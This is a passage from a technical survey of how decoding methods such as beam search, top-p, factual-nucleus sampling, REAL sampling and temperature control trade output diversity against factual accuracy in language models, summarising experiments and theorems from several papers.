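Massarelli and colleagues' annotators found the same share of distinct supported sentences, 20.1%, for top-k and beam search. Top-k's share of repetitions was 23 percentage points lower than beam search's, and its share of distinct false statements was about 18 points higher, so nearly all the variety that sampling added to the checkable content was false.

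Beam search also did poorly. Its 20.1% amounts to about one distinct true statement per five-sentence text. Since the prompts were sentences from Wikipedia, a text that only copied its prompt would reach that figure. Some beam-search texts did much better. A continuation about the Boston gangster Whitey Bulger described his capture in Santa Monica, conviction, sentence and death in prison before repeating itself.

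Randomness cannot be the only cause of the errors. Greedy decoding is not random, yet annotators found support in Wikipedia for only 42% of its checkable sentences, about the same as for top-k. Part of beam search's advantage must therefore come from something else, plausibly from comparing longer stretches of text before choosing a word, or from copying the prompt more often.

Counting distinct claims instead of n-grams would not reveal this either. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) counted distinct claims in 1.7 million answers from 27 models. They found that the variety of claims had generally grown since late 2022, but even the most varied model, GPT-5, produced less variety than a sample of web search results. They did not check how many claims were true, and they name factuality as something to consider alongside their measure.

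### Delayed beam search

Massarelli and colleagues wanted the variety of sampling without its errors. Their *delayed beam search* samples the first $L$ tokens of each sentence and completes the rest by beam search. When $L$ is large, the method behaves like ordinary sampling. The best setting sampled only the first token ($L=1$), drawing it from the 100 most probable, and used a beam of six for the rest of the sentence.

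Delayed beam search, which picked one token per sentence at random, produced nearly twice as many distinct 4-grams as plain beam search. Annotators also found more distinct true statements in its output than in top-k's (23% against 20%) and fewer distinct false ones (23% against 29%), although top-k repeated itself less. Compared with plain beam search, however, it added about three percentage points of true statements and about twelve of false ones.

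A continuation about Princess Margaret shows both effects. One sentence begins with the sampled token "She" and correctly states that she married Antony Armstrong-Jones in 1960. Another begins with "After" and states that she married Peter Townsend after her divorce in 1978, although she never remarried. The opening "After" made a later event necessary, and the search filled in a false one.

### Why the first word is a safer place for randomness

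A sentence about Titan can begin with "Titan", "In", "The" or "Christiaan", and each opening can lead to a true statement, but after "Huygens discovered Titan in", only one year is correct. Suppose a sentence has three places where only one token is correct, and the model gives that token a probability of 0.8 each time. Sampling gets all three right 51% of the time, since $0.8^3=0.512$, while always taking the most probable token gets them right every time. As with Titan and Rhea, taking the most probable token only helps when that token is the right one.

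Errors in real text do cluster late in the sentence. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) labelled false words and phrases in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. The error rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence, 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six. By type of word, it was 36% for numbers, 31% for proper nouns and 12% for prepositions and similar words. Part of the pattern arises because sentences often open with a word like "he", which Yeh and colleagues count as correct. A top-k sentence about Bulger also goes wrong late, beginning correctly with his sentencing in 2013 and ending with a release in 2014 that never happened.

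Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin its answers to school mathematics problems with a particular token, then let it continue normally. It answered 87.7% of problems correctly with the most probable first token and 85.4% with the twentieth most probable, which it would choose about once in 77,000 attempts. With the twentieth, the rest of the answer also varied more in meaning than under ordinary sampling. An improbable opening may do more harm before post-training, since accuracy declined with less probable openings in the base version of another model, Gemma4-31B.

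Temperature cannot produce this effect because it acts on every token. In the same experiment, a temperature of 2 raised the probability of the twentieth opening to only 0.2% and also flattened the probabilities at every later step. Delayed beam search turns off the randomness after the first token, and more recent rules, such as the one in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022), reduce it gradually through the sentence.

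### How far the results extend

The sampling in these experiments was cautious. Massarelli and colleagues chose the settings that gave the largest number of distinct supported sentences with their smallest model, which were $k=2$ for top-k and $p=0.4$ for top-p. At $p=0.4$, top-p always picks the most likely token when that token's probability is at least 0.4. They report that larger values of $k$ and $p$ made the errors worse, so the results probably understate the errors that sampling causes at common settings such as $k=40$ or $p=0.95$.

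More randomness would also have added little variety between sentences. With the smallest model, an average of 2.4 of the five sentences were distinct under greedy decoding, 4.6 at $k=2$ and 5.0 at $k=100$. From $k=2$ to $k=100$, a score for shared vocabulary with the Wikipedia page fell from 260 to 203, which suggests that relevance declined too. The experiment did not include temperature.

The automatic checker recognised only 46% of the sentences that annotators found supported and 6% of those they found refuted, which makes text look far more accurate than it is. For top-k, annotators found 27 sentences in a hundred supported and 39 refuted, an accuracy of 41%. The checker should correctly identify about 12 of the supported sentences and 2 of the refuted ones, which would put accuracy at 85%. Its false alarms lower that to the reported 70%. The annotators confirmed that beam search was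 more accurate than top-k, but the checker's percentages are less reliable than theirs.

Wikipedia was the only reference, so true statements missing from it counted as uncheckable, and the checker favoured text that resembled Wikipedia. Treating each sentence as a single claim also hides errors. For example, the sentence about Bulger's sentencing and release is only half true. The topics were also unusually easy, since random Wikipedia pages gave fewer supported sentences than the most visited ones.

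The models were small by present standards, and the gap between methods has narrowed since. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured the share of correct facts in text by Llama2-7B-Chat. It was 47.8% with beam search, 44.7% with greedy decoding and 44.1% with top-k, a much smaller spread than the annotators found in 2019. One reason is that post-training had concentrated the model's probabilities, which left less room for the decoding methods to differ. Average entropy per token on news prompts fell from 2.37 to 0.52. In summarisation, where a source document limits what the text can say, *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) still cites evidence that beam search is more factual than random sampling.

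For a much larger model, temperature can make almost no difference to the hallucination rate. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Without web search, its hallucination rate was 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1.

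## Sampling rules that vary the randomness within a sentence

Delayed beam search picked only the first word of each sentence at random. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues reduced the randomness more gradually, with a cutoff rule that admits fewer candidate words as the sentence goes on. They also built FactualityPrompts, a benchmark that other researchers have since used to compare decoding methods.

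### The FactualityPrompts benchmark

FactualityPrompts consists of 16,000 short statements, half true and half false, for a model to continue. They come from FEVER, a fact-checking collection whose annotators paraphrased or altered sentences from Wikipedia. One true statement is that Michael Jordan helped to popularise the NBA, and a false one is that *Modern Family* is a Dutch sitcom.

A program first skips generated sentences that probably contain nothing to check, such as questions, first-person sentences and sentences without names. It then calculates two measures. The *named-entity error* is the share of names, dates and similar items in the output that don't appear on the relevant Wikipedia page. The *entailment ratio* is the share of outputs that follow from the most similar sentences on that page, according to a separate model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another.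 An output that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts counts as a failure.

The two measures miss different errors. The false claim that Giovanni Cassini discovered Titan in 1655 has a named-entity error of zero, because Wikipedia's page on Titan mentions both Cassini and 1655, but the entailment model should reject it. A true detail counts against the output on both measures if the page doesn't include it.

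Lee and colleagues compared the measures with human labels for 200 outputs. One researcher's factuality labels had a correlation of 0.81 with the entailment ratio and −0.77 with the named-entity error. When the labels were instead decided by majority vote among this researcher and two crowdworkers, the correlations were only 0.47 and −0.46. The crowdworkers may have been less careful, but the stronger correlations depend on one person's judgment.

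### Larger models still lose accuracy when they sample

Lee and colleagues tested models of five sizes, all trained on the same text. The table gives results for three of them on true prompts. Diversity is the distinct-4 score across ten continuations of each prompt.

| Parameters | Decoding | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity | Outputs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
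| 126 million | Top-p, p = 0.9 | 63.7% | 0.9% | 0.90 | 0.6% |
| 126 million | Greedy | 48.6% | 8.4% | 0.03 | 59.1% |
| 8.3 billion | Top-p, p = 0.9 | 40.6% | 7.1% | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| 8.3 billion | Greedy | 28.1% | 22.8% | 0.07 | 19.4% |
| 530 billion | Top-p, p = 0.9 | 33.3% | 11.8% | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| 530 billion | Greedy | 20.9% | 31.9% | 0.08 | 15.9% |

Under top-p sampling, the largest model made about half as many named-entity errors as the smallest, and its text was just as diverse. But sampling still made the text much less accurate. The 530-billion-parameter model using top-p did worse on both factuality measures than a model one sixty-fourth its size using greedy decoding. Compared with greedy decoding, top-p raised the error rate by 31% in the smallest model and by 60% in the largest.

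The diversity scores exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Greedy decoding produces the same continuation all ten times, so its score can't exceed 0.10 even if that continuation never repeats itself. The last column is better evidence of blandness within a text, and by that measure greedy decoding improved a great deal with model size.

False prompts led to more errors, and the effect grew with model size, from 4 percentage points in the smallest model to 7 in the largest. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at imitating the prompt, including its falsehoods. After the false statement about *Modern Family*, greedy decoding generated the further claim that the show was the first Dutch series produced in high definition.

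Greedy decoding from the largest model also made mistakes after true prompts. For example, it attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Both write similar novels, so their names probably occur in similar contexts in the training text.

### Factual-nucleus sampling

Lee and colleagues' rule, *factual-nucleus sampling*, is top-p sampling with a $p$ that shrinks during each sentence:

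$$p_t=\max\{\omega,\;p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

Here $t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ sets how fast $p$ shrinks, and $\omega$ is its minimum. After a full stop, $t$ goes back to 1. The table gives the values for $p=0.9$, $\lambda=0.9$ and $\omega=0.3$. The last column is the number of tokens the rule would keep if five candidates had probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05 at every position.

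| Position in the sentence | $p_t$ | Candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 12 and later | 0.30 | 1 |

In this example, the rule is the same as greedy decoding from the seventh token on. After the eleventh, it takes the top token unless the probabilities are so spread out that no token reaches 0.3.

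The results for a 1.3-billion-parameter model show what each part of the rule contributes. All versions start from $p=0.9$, and those that shrink $p$ use $\lambda=0.9$.

| Rule | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity | Outputs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Shrinking p | 41.1% | 10.8% | 0.43 | 30.7% |
| Shrinking p, reset at each sentence | 41.5% | 10.3% | 0.52 | 10.3% |
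| The same with a floor of 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| The same with a floor of 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

Without the reset, $p$ falls below 0.01 by the 44th token, so the rest of the text is practically greedy and often loops. The reset removes two thirds of the loops while barely lowering accuracy. The floor on $p$ then controls the trade-off between accuracy and diversity. With a floor of 0.3, the rule achieves 82% of greedy decoding's reduction in named-entity errors. Raising the floor to 0.7 lowers this to half of greedy decoding's reduction but keeps much more diversity.

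Lowering $p$ for the whole text would also reduce errors, so factual-nucleus sampling is worth using only if it works better than that simpler change. Lee and colleagues ran ordinary top-p at six values of $p$ from 0.9 down to 0.3. Factual-nucleus sampling produced fewer named-entity errors than top-p at the same diversity, across the whole range. Chang and colleagues, whose own method is described below, later repeated the comparison with a different model and found an advantage over top-p only at low diversity.

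Position in a sentence is a crude guide to where facts occur. The date in "In 1655, Huygens discovered Titan" comes right after the first word, when $p$ is still about 0.8. Chang and colleagues also doubt that the pattern holds in every language or in computer code.

### Training that puts facts in context

Lee and colleagues also tried to improve the probabilities themselves. Further training on Wikipedia made almost no difference to the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They suspected that pronouns were one reason. Developers cut long pages into chunks for training, so a model may read that "he" was a senator from Illinois without seeing who "he" is. They therefore put the page's title in front of every sentence. They also counted the training loss only for the second half of each sentence, where a wrong word is more likely to make the statement false.

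With factual-nucleus sampling, adding titles cut the named-entity error from 42.1% to 27.6%, and changing the loss cut it further to 23.6%. Changing the loss had little effect without the titles. The table shows results for the largest model with both changes.

| 530-billion-parameter model | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, greedy decoding | 20.9% | 31.9% | 0.08 |
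| Original, top-p | 33.3% | 11.8% | 0.90 |
| Retrained, top-p | 18.3% | 19.3% | 0.68 |
| Retrained, factual-nucleus sampling | 14.5% | 25.5% | 0.33 |

After retraining, ordinary top-p sampling made fewer named-entity errors than greedy decoding had made before, with far more variety. In the smaller model without retraining, factual-nucleus sampling with $\lambda=0.5$ and a floor of 0.2 had a named-entity error of 39.3%, slightly below the 39.9% for greedy decoding, and a diversity of 0.38 instead of 0.05. Retraining looks less favourable on the entailment ratio, which is still highest for greedy decoding from the original large model. Retraining also reduced diversity at the same $p$, and factual-nucleus sampling then halved what was left. Lee and colleagues read the low diversity as a sign that the trade-off remains.

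### REAL sampling: is the model unsure, or is the question open?

A more direct way to find risky positions is to measure the model's uncertainty, usually as the entropy of its next-token probabilities. But high entropy has two causes. After "The film's screenwriter is", a model may spread its probability over many names because it hasn't learned the right one. At the start of a sentence, it may do so just as widely over many words because they are all acceptable. Sampling rules that use only these probabilities can't distinguish the two cases, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also points out.

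Chang, Peng and colleagues, in *REAL Sampling* (2025), distinguish them by comparing models of different sizes. Larger models tend to know more names, so their entropy falls in the screenwriter case. At the start of a sentence it stays about the same, because more knowledge does not reduce the number of acceptable words. Extending this trend gives an estimate of the entropy that an infinitely large model would have, $H_\infty$. REAL sampling treats anything above it as a risk of hallucination and lowers the top-p threshold accordingly:

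$$p=\exp\!\left(-\frac{H-H_\infty}{c}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model that writes the text, and the constant $c$ controls how strongly the rule reacts. Suppose $H$ is 2.0 in both cases, and $H_\infty$ is 0.5 for the screenwriter's name and 1.9 for the new sentence. With $c=1$, the threshold is 0.22 for the name and 0.90 for the new sentence. With $c=2$, the thresholds rise to 0.47 and 0.95, so the text becomes more varied and less safe.

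To estimate $H_\infty$, Chang and colleagues fit a curve to the entropies of seven models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and share the same training text:

$$H(x)=H_\infty+b\left(\frac{a_0}{\sqrt{x}}+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{a_k}{x^k}\right)$$

The variable $x$ is a rescaled logarithm of model size. None of the coefficients can be negative, so the curve never rises, and the part in brackets approaches zero as $x$ grows. Running seven models for every token would be slow, so a separate 70-million-parameter model learns to predict the curve from the preceding text. This needs no human labels and adds about 11% to the generation time.

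The model is too small to store facts such as how many writers a particular film had, but it learns that entropy should be high at the start of a clause and low where a name should come next. In practice, REAL sampling therefore also relies on rough patterns in language, though it learns them from data instead of counting tokens since the last full stop.

Chang and colleagues justify the exponential formula mathematically. They prove that with $c=1$ the threshold never exceeds the total probability of the correct answers, provided that the estimate of $H_\infty$ is exact, the correct answers rank above the wrong ones and the model gives them the right relative probabilities. For example, suppose two correct answers have a probability of 0.3 each and four wrong ones have 0.1 each. The entropy is 1.64. An ideal model would split its probability equally between the two correct answers, which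 gives an entropy of 0.69. The formula with $c=1$ then sets $p$ to 0.39, so top-p keeps both correct answers and removes all the wrong ones. Ordinary top-p at 0.9 would also keep three wrong answers.

Those conditions are hard to meet. If a model wrongly assigns a high probability to Rhea as Saturn's largest moon, its entropy is low, so the rule treats the risk as small, and even a low threshold would keep Rhea as the top answer. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that even an infinitely large model might not have the ideal probabilities, because its training data would still be limited.

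### Results for REAL sampling

Chang and colleagues compared REAL sampling with 13 other methods on FactualityPrompts, using Pythia 6.9B to generate text. They varied each method's main setting, as in a temperature sweep. At equal diversity, REAL sampling produced more factual text than top-p and every other rule that only removes candidates. Most existing rules did not consistently beat top-p.

Combining REAL sampling with contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that are much more probable under a large model than under a small one, gave the best results and beat all 13 methods. At some settings, the combination produced text that was more factual than text from greedy decoding and more diverse than text from top-p at 0.5. REAL sampling also helped two models from other families, OPT and OpenLLaMA2, although the small predictor had learned only from Pythia.

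Chang and colleagues tested a rule that uses entropy alone, lowering $p$ wherever the model's own entropy is high. It did much worse than REAL sampling because it also removes good ways to start a sentence.

In a human evaluation, two workers per prompt compared single-sentence continuations of 100 true prompts. The methods had similar diversity. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the method named first.

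| Comparison | Factuality | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| REAL against top-p | 26 / 53.5 / 20.5 | 29.5 / 53.5 / 17 |
| Contrastive decoding against top-p | 31 / 49.5 / 19.5 | 34.5 / 46 / 19.5 |
| REAL against contrastive decoding | 22.5 / 46.5 / 31 | 25.5 / 49 / 25.5 |
| Both combined against top-p | 35.5 / 43 / 21.5 | 38 / 44 / 18 |

Only the combination was significantly more factual than top-p. REAL sampling alone was significantly better than top-p in overall quality, but its lead in factuality could be due to chance, and it lost to contrastive decoding on factuality more often than it won. Agreement between workers was low, with a correlation of 0.37 for factuality and 0.24 for overall quality. The human evidence for REAL sampling on its own is therefore much weaker than the automatic scores suggest.

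REAL sampling still has a setting that trades variety against accuracy. Chang and colleagues note that some of the diversity in sampled text consists of hallucinations, so a rule that removes them also reduces measured diversity. Similarly, most of the extra variety in Massarelli and colleagues' top-k texts came from false statements.

### Selective sampling

A third approach learns from examples where randomness does harm. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, use mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answer. They define the *sampling risk* at each point in a solution as

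$$\text{risk}(x)=R(x)-\mathbb{E}_{v\sim Q}\big[R(x,v)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, and $R(x)$ is 1 if greedy decoding from $x$ reaches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The second term is the average result when the next token $v$ is random and all later tokens are greedy. The risk is therefore the drop in accuracy that one random choice causes.

In one problem, a girl buys football boots at two thirds of their original price of 30 yen. After "So the cleats cost", Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gives "20" a probability of 0.68 and "30" a probability of 0.32. It reaches the correct total of 115 yen after "20", but 105 after "30". The risk of a wrong total is 0.32 under plain sampling, and a temperature of 3 raises it to 0.44. Ordinary cutoff rules would usually keep both numbers, since neither is improbable. At many other points, the next word affects only the phrasing, so the risk is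 zero.

To produce training data, Troshin and colleagues took problems that the model solved with greedy decoding. At each position, they tried the eight most probable tokens and completed each version greedily. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the risk from the model's internal activations. During generation, the method uses greedy decoding at risky positions. Elsewhere it allows a high temperature with min-p, a cutoff rule that here removes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability.

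The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against diversity that results from varying the temperature, so higher is better. Diversity counts only correct solutions, which keeps nonsense from improving the score.

| Method | GSM8K (school mathematics) | GSM-Symbolic (variants of those problems) | Competition prealgebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Temperature based on entropy | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
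| Min-p | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Selective sampling | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The existing methods mostly followed the same curve, while selective sampling moved above it. Selective sampling made little difference at temperatures up to 0.5, because sampling rarely picks a bad token there anyway. Its lead over min-p grew at higher temperatures.

Entropy-based dynamic temperature (EDT), in the second row, lowers the temperature where entropy is low and leaves it almost unchanged where entropy is high. The boots problem requires nearly the opposite, because randomness does harm at the choice between 20 and 30, where entropy is high. The risky positions in Troshin and colleagues' data tended to have high entropy, but a classifier trained on actual outcomes was more useful than entropy alone.

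A classifier trained on the competition problems also worked on GSM-Symbolic, and the method slightly improved results on multiple-choice questions about law, philosophy, history and psychology. But each model needs its own classifier, and the training requires answers that a program can check. That makes the method hard to extend to biographies or news, where each sentence may contain several claims and there is no single final answer.

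### Tests on newer models

Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Odysseus Navigates the Sirens' Song*, look for risky positions inside the model, with no extra training. A language model processes text in successive layers, and a program can convert the state of each layer into next-token probabilities. For a word like "was", the early layers already come close to the final answer. For "Isaac Newton" they differ from it for longer, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that the model is retrieving a fact. Their rule lowers the temperature where the average KL divergence $D$ between the final layer and the earlier ones is large:

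$$T=T_0\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^{D/\sigma}$$

The temperature halves each time $D$ grows by $\sigma$, and $T_0$ is set so that the temperature is 1 when $D$ is average. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B (2024) continuing Wikipedia articles. FactScore is the share of individual claims that a reference source supports.

| Sampling rule | FactScore | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 42.8% | 63.0% |
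| Plain sampling with varying temperature | 45.1% | 64.8% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 53.5% | 49.0% |
| Top-k with varying temperature | 55.5% | 49.7% |

Both scores rose, so the method shifts the trade-off. But factuality rose by about two percentage points, whereas changing from plain sampling to top-k raises it by nearly eleven and greatly reduces diversity. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on questions that require several steps of reasoning also rose, from 76.9% to 78.4%, and outputs became more varied. Luo and colleagues point out that their rule can't supply facts the model never learned or correct errors from its training data.

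For models released in 2025, the published tests mostly measure accuracy alone. In *The End of Manual Decoding*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) added small networks that predict a temperature and a top-p value for every token. On four mathematics benchmarks, this raised average accuracy over plain sampling from 56.6% to 58.1% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, and from 56.1% to 56.5% for Qwen3-30B. The method did about as well as the best single setting, which Wang and colleagues found by tuning on the test questions. Varying the randomness therefore saved the work of finding a good fixed setting, but was little more accurate than using one.

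Training on correctness seems to achieve more. In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to choose a temperature for each token, with a reward only if the final answer was right. In tests mainly on Qwen3-4B, with a limited number of tokens per answer, their method improved single-attempt accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 10.2% over the best fixed strategy. Training was unstable until they excluded tokens the model already gave a probability above 0.95, where temperature hardly matters. Choosing one decoding strategy for the whole answer gained only 2–3% in a separate test with several attempts per problem. They did not test whether factual writing improved.

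The benefit of adjusting the temperature at every token is doubtful in ordinary conversation. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (Kong and Lin, 2026) compared EDT with fixed temperatures and with a new method that chooses one temperature per prompt, based on the kind of situation the prompt describes. The model was again Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Method | Goals achieved in social dialogues | Win rate on open-ended instructions | Score in two-turn conversations |
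|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature 0.7 | 0.780 | 25.7% | 7.83 |
| Fixed temperature 1 | 0.769 | 23.4% | 7.61 |
| EDT (varies by token) | 0.767 | 25.6% | 6.74 |
| Kong and Lin (varies by prompt) | 0.802 | 30.0% | 7.91 |

EDT did no better than a fixed temperature of 0.7 on any of the three tests and much worse on one. Kong and Lin's own method had a clear advantage only on open-ended instructions, and on school mathematics it did worse than greedy decoding. Language models gave all the scores in the table, and none of the scores separates false answers from dull ones.

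Most of these methods also need the model's internal activations, which companies don't provide to outside users of models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Kong and Lin used Llama for that reason. Only the companies could apply such methods to their chat systems. Aboulalaâ describes top-p as the default at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2026.

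## Why temperature and cutoffs let in wrong words: tests on 14 models

Every sampling rule described so far, including those that adjust to the position in a sentence, depends on the model's probabilities. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for the faults in those probabilities that make it so hard to gain variety without letting in wrong words. For example, GPT-5.5 nearly always answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city in the world. A higher temperature would make thousands of equally good answers more likely, but it would also do the same for words that are not cities.

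Tests on 14 language models point to two faults. Models rank some acceptable tokens below unacceptable ones. They also concentrate probability on a few acceptable tokens and spread the rest over a very long tail of both acceptable and unacceptable tokens.

### Validity and diversity

Let $V$ be the set of acceptable outputs for a prompt, and $p(y)$ the probability that the system produces the output $y$. *Validity* is the share of the probability that falls on acceptable outputs. *Diversity* here measures how evenly the system spreads that share over them:

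$$\text{Val}(p)=\sum_{y\in V}p(y),\qquad \text{Div}(p)=\frac{e^{H(\tilde p)}}{|V|}$$

In the second formula, $\tilde p$ is $p$ restricted to the acceptable outputs and rescaled to sum to 1, $H$ is the entropy and $|V|$ is the number of acceptable outputs. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of outputs. If "hot" and "cold" are the only acceptable words and have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the effective number is 1.65 and diversity is 0.82. Both measures run from 0 to 1. Nonsense lowers validity and does not raise diversity, but it can raise distinct-n.

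The definition treats all acceptable outputs as equally good. A model that wrote "hot" eight times in ten, as people do, would therefore fall short of the ideal, even though its training loss could not be lower. Equal probabilities are clearly right for picking a random city or rolling a die, but the case for them is weaker in ordinary prose, where some acceptable wordings are better than others.

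Banayeeanzade and colleagues define both faults as failures of calibration at a single step. A model has *order calibration* if every acceptable next token is at least as probable as every unacceptable one. *Shape calibration* is stricter and requires each token's probability to be proportional to the number of acceptable outputs that continue from it. When the task is to name a US state, "New" should be four times as probable as "Texas" because four states begin with "New", and a token that doesn't lead to any state should have a probability of zero.

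A short story by Qwen3.5-35B shows a failure of order, in which the model ranks a wrong token above good ones. The story begins with "In", and the researchers tried next tokens from across the ranking. The token at rank 208, "eeded", gives "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." Tokens that lead to good openings rank far lower, such as those for "In Eco-Station 42" at rank 10,002 and "In cartoons, the sky is always blue" at rank 42,273, so any cutoff that keeps either of these also keeps "eeded".

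### How a long tail responds to temperature

Suppose three acceptable tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and 1,000 unacceptable tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. Each unacceptable token has a probability of only 0.0001, so every acceptable token ranks above every unacceptable one.

| Temperature | Probability of drawing a bad token | Diversity of the acceptable tokens |
|---|---|---|
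| 0.5 | 0.002% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.78 |
| 1.2 | 30% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 87% | 0.93 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 triples the risk of a wrong word and adds little diversity. At a temperature of 2, the formula takes the square root of each token's probability before rescaling, which multiplies the best token's weight by 1.3 and each bad token's weight by 100. Each bad token is still unlikely, but there are a thousand of them, and together they outweigh the best token.

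Small risks also add up over a text. If each of 20 steps has a 3% chance of producing a bad token, 54% of texts contain no bad tokens, since $0.97^{20}=0.54$. For 97% of texts to contain none, the risk per step would have to be about 0.15%.

A text with 20 positions like the one in the table has $3^{20}$ acceptable versions, about 3.5 billion. At temperature 1, the effective number of versions is about 24 million, but only 12% of the outputs are clean. At temperature 0.65, 98% are clean, and the effective number falls to about 200,000.

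### The theorem about cutoff rules

Cutoff rules are meant to prevent wrong words by removing the tail, the least likely tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues define a cutoff rule as any procedure that sorts the tokens by probability and keeps everything above some point. That point may depend on the preceding text in any way, so the definition covers top-k, top-p and the shrinking thresholds of factual-nucleus and REAL sampling.

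At each step, *precision* is the share of the kept tokens that are acceptable, and *recall* is the share of the acceptable outputs that the system can still reach. Over a whole text, both multiply:

$$\text{precision}=\prod_{t}\alpha_t,\qquad \text{recall}=\prod_{t}\beta_t$$

At step $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the average precision for texts that are still acceptable, and $\beta_t$ is the average recall for acceptable outputs that have survived the earlier cutoffs.

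The theorem assumes that $m$ of the steps are hard. At a hard step, any cutoff that holds the precision loss $-\log\alpha_t$ to at most $\eta$ has a recall loss $-\log\beta_t$ of at least $\rho$. If the whole text has a precision of at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{recall}\le\exp\!\left(-\rho\left(m-\frac{-\log(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)\right)$$

as long as the inner bracket is positive. The proof treats precision as a budget. The logarithmic losses of all the steps add up to at most $-\log(1-\delta)$, so only a limited number of steps can lose more than $\eta$. Every other hard step must use a strict cutoff and pay $\rho$ in recall.

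For example, suppose keeping bad tokens to 5% at a hard step means losing at least half of the acceptable outputs. A system that must produce acceptable texts 90% of the time can let bad tokens exceed 5% at only two steps, because $0.95^2$ is 0.90 and $0.95^3$ is 0.86. With 20 hard steps, at least 18 each remove half or more of the remaining acceptable outputs, so the system can produce at most one in 260,000 of them.

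The theorem also assumes that the decoder draws uniformly from the tokens it keeps. Real cutoff rules keep the model's relative probabilities, so a bad token just above the cutoff does less damage than the theorem implies, and a good one there adds less variety. The theorem does not establish whether hard steps exist or how common they are, so experiments have to test both.

### The theorem about temperature

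Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a similar limit for temperature. They assume that the ranking is perfect, that all acceptable outputs have the same length, and that the number of acceptable next tokens, $v$, depends only on the position. They also assume that probabilities fall geometrically with rank, so that each token is $q$ times as probable as the one above it. Raising the temperature moves $q$ closer to 1.

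Under these assumptions, the $v$ acceptable tokens at a step have a total probability of $1-q^{v}$. If the whole text is to be acceptable with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, each step must be at least that safe, so $q^{v}\le\varepsilon$. This forces $q$ down and makes the acceptable tokens unequal. Entropy adds up over the steps, so diversity multiplies, and the result is

$$\text{Div}(p)\le e^{-m\,c(\varepsilon)}$$

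where $m$ is now the number of positions with at least two acceptable tokens. The constant $c(\varepsilon)$ is positive and approaches $\ln 2$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. For nearly perfect validity, each such position therefore cuts diversity at least roughly in half.

With two acceptable tokens and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $q$ can be at most 0.1. The better token then gets at least 91% of the acceptable probability, and diversity at that step is at most 0.68. Twenty such steps can produce about a million acceptable texts, but the effective number is at most about 440.

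In this idealised setting, a cutoff would remove the conflict. Keeping exactly $v$ tokens excludes every bad token, and a very high temperature then makes the remaining ones almost equally likely. The theorem's limit therefore applies only to temperature used without a cutoff. Actual tails would make the conflict worse, because in the three models that Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured, probabilities fall geometrically only among the top-ranked tokens and much more slowly further down.

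### Judging thousands of possible next words

To measure how often the ranking fails, the researchers had to determine which tokens are acceptable in open-ended writing. They forced a model to use a candidate token, let it finish the text by greedy decoding, and had Qwen3.5-35B judge the result. A token counted as acceptable if the text scored at least 9 out of 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality.

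They then extended this to trees of three consecutive tokens. At each step they tried every tenth token down to rank 1,000, or 100 candidates, so each tree had a million branches. They built ten trees from prompts for stories, jokes, poems and similar tasks. Even with the best possible cutoff, they had to sacrifice either precision or recall, and this trade-off got worse from the first token to the third.

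Part of that growth may come from the labelling, which counted a token as acceptable if at least one text containing it passed. A token at the first step appears in up to 10,000 texts, while a token at the third step appears in only one, so it has only one chance to be counted as acceptable.

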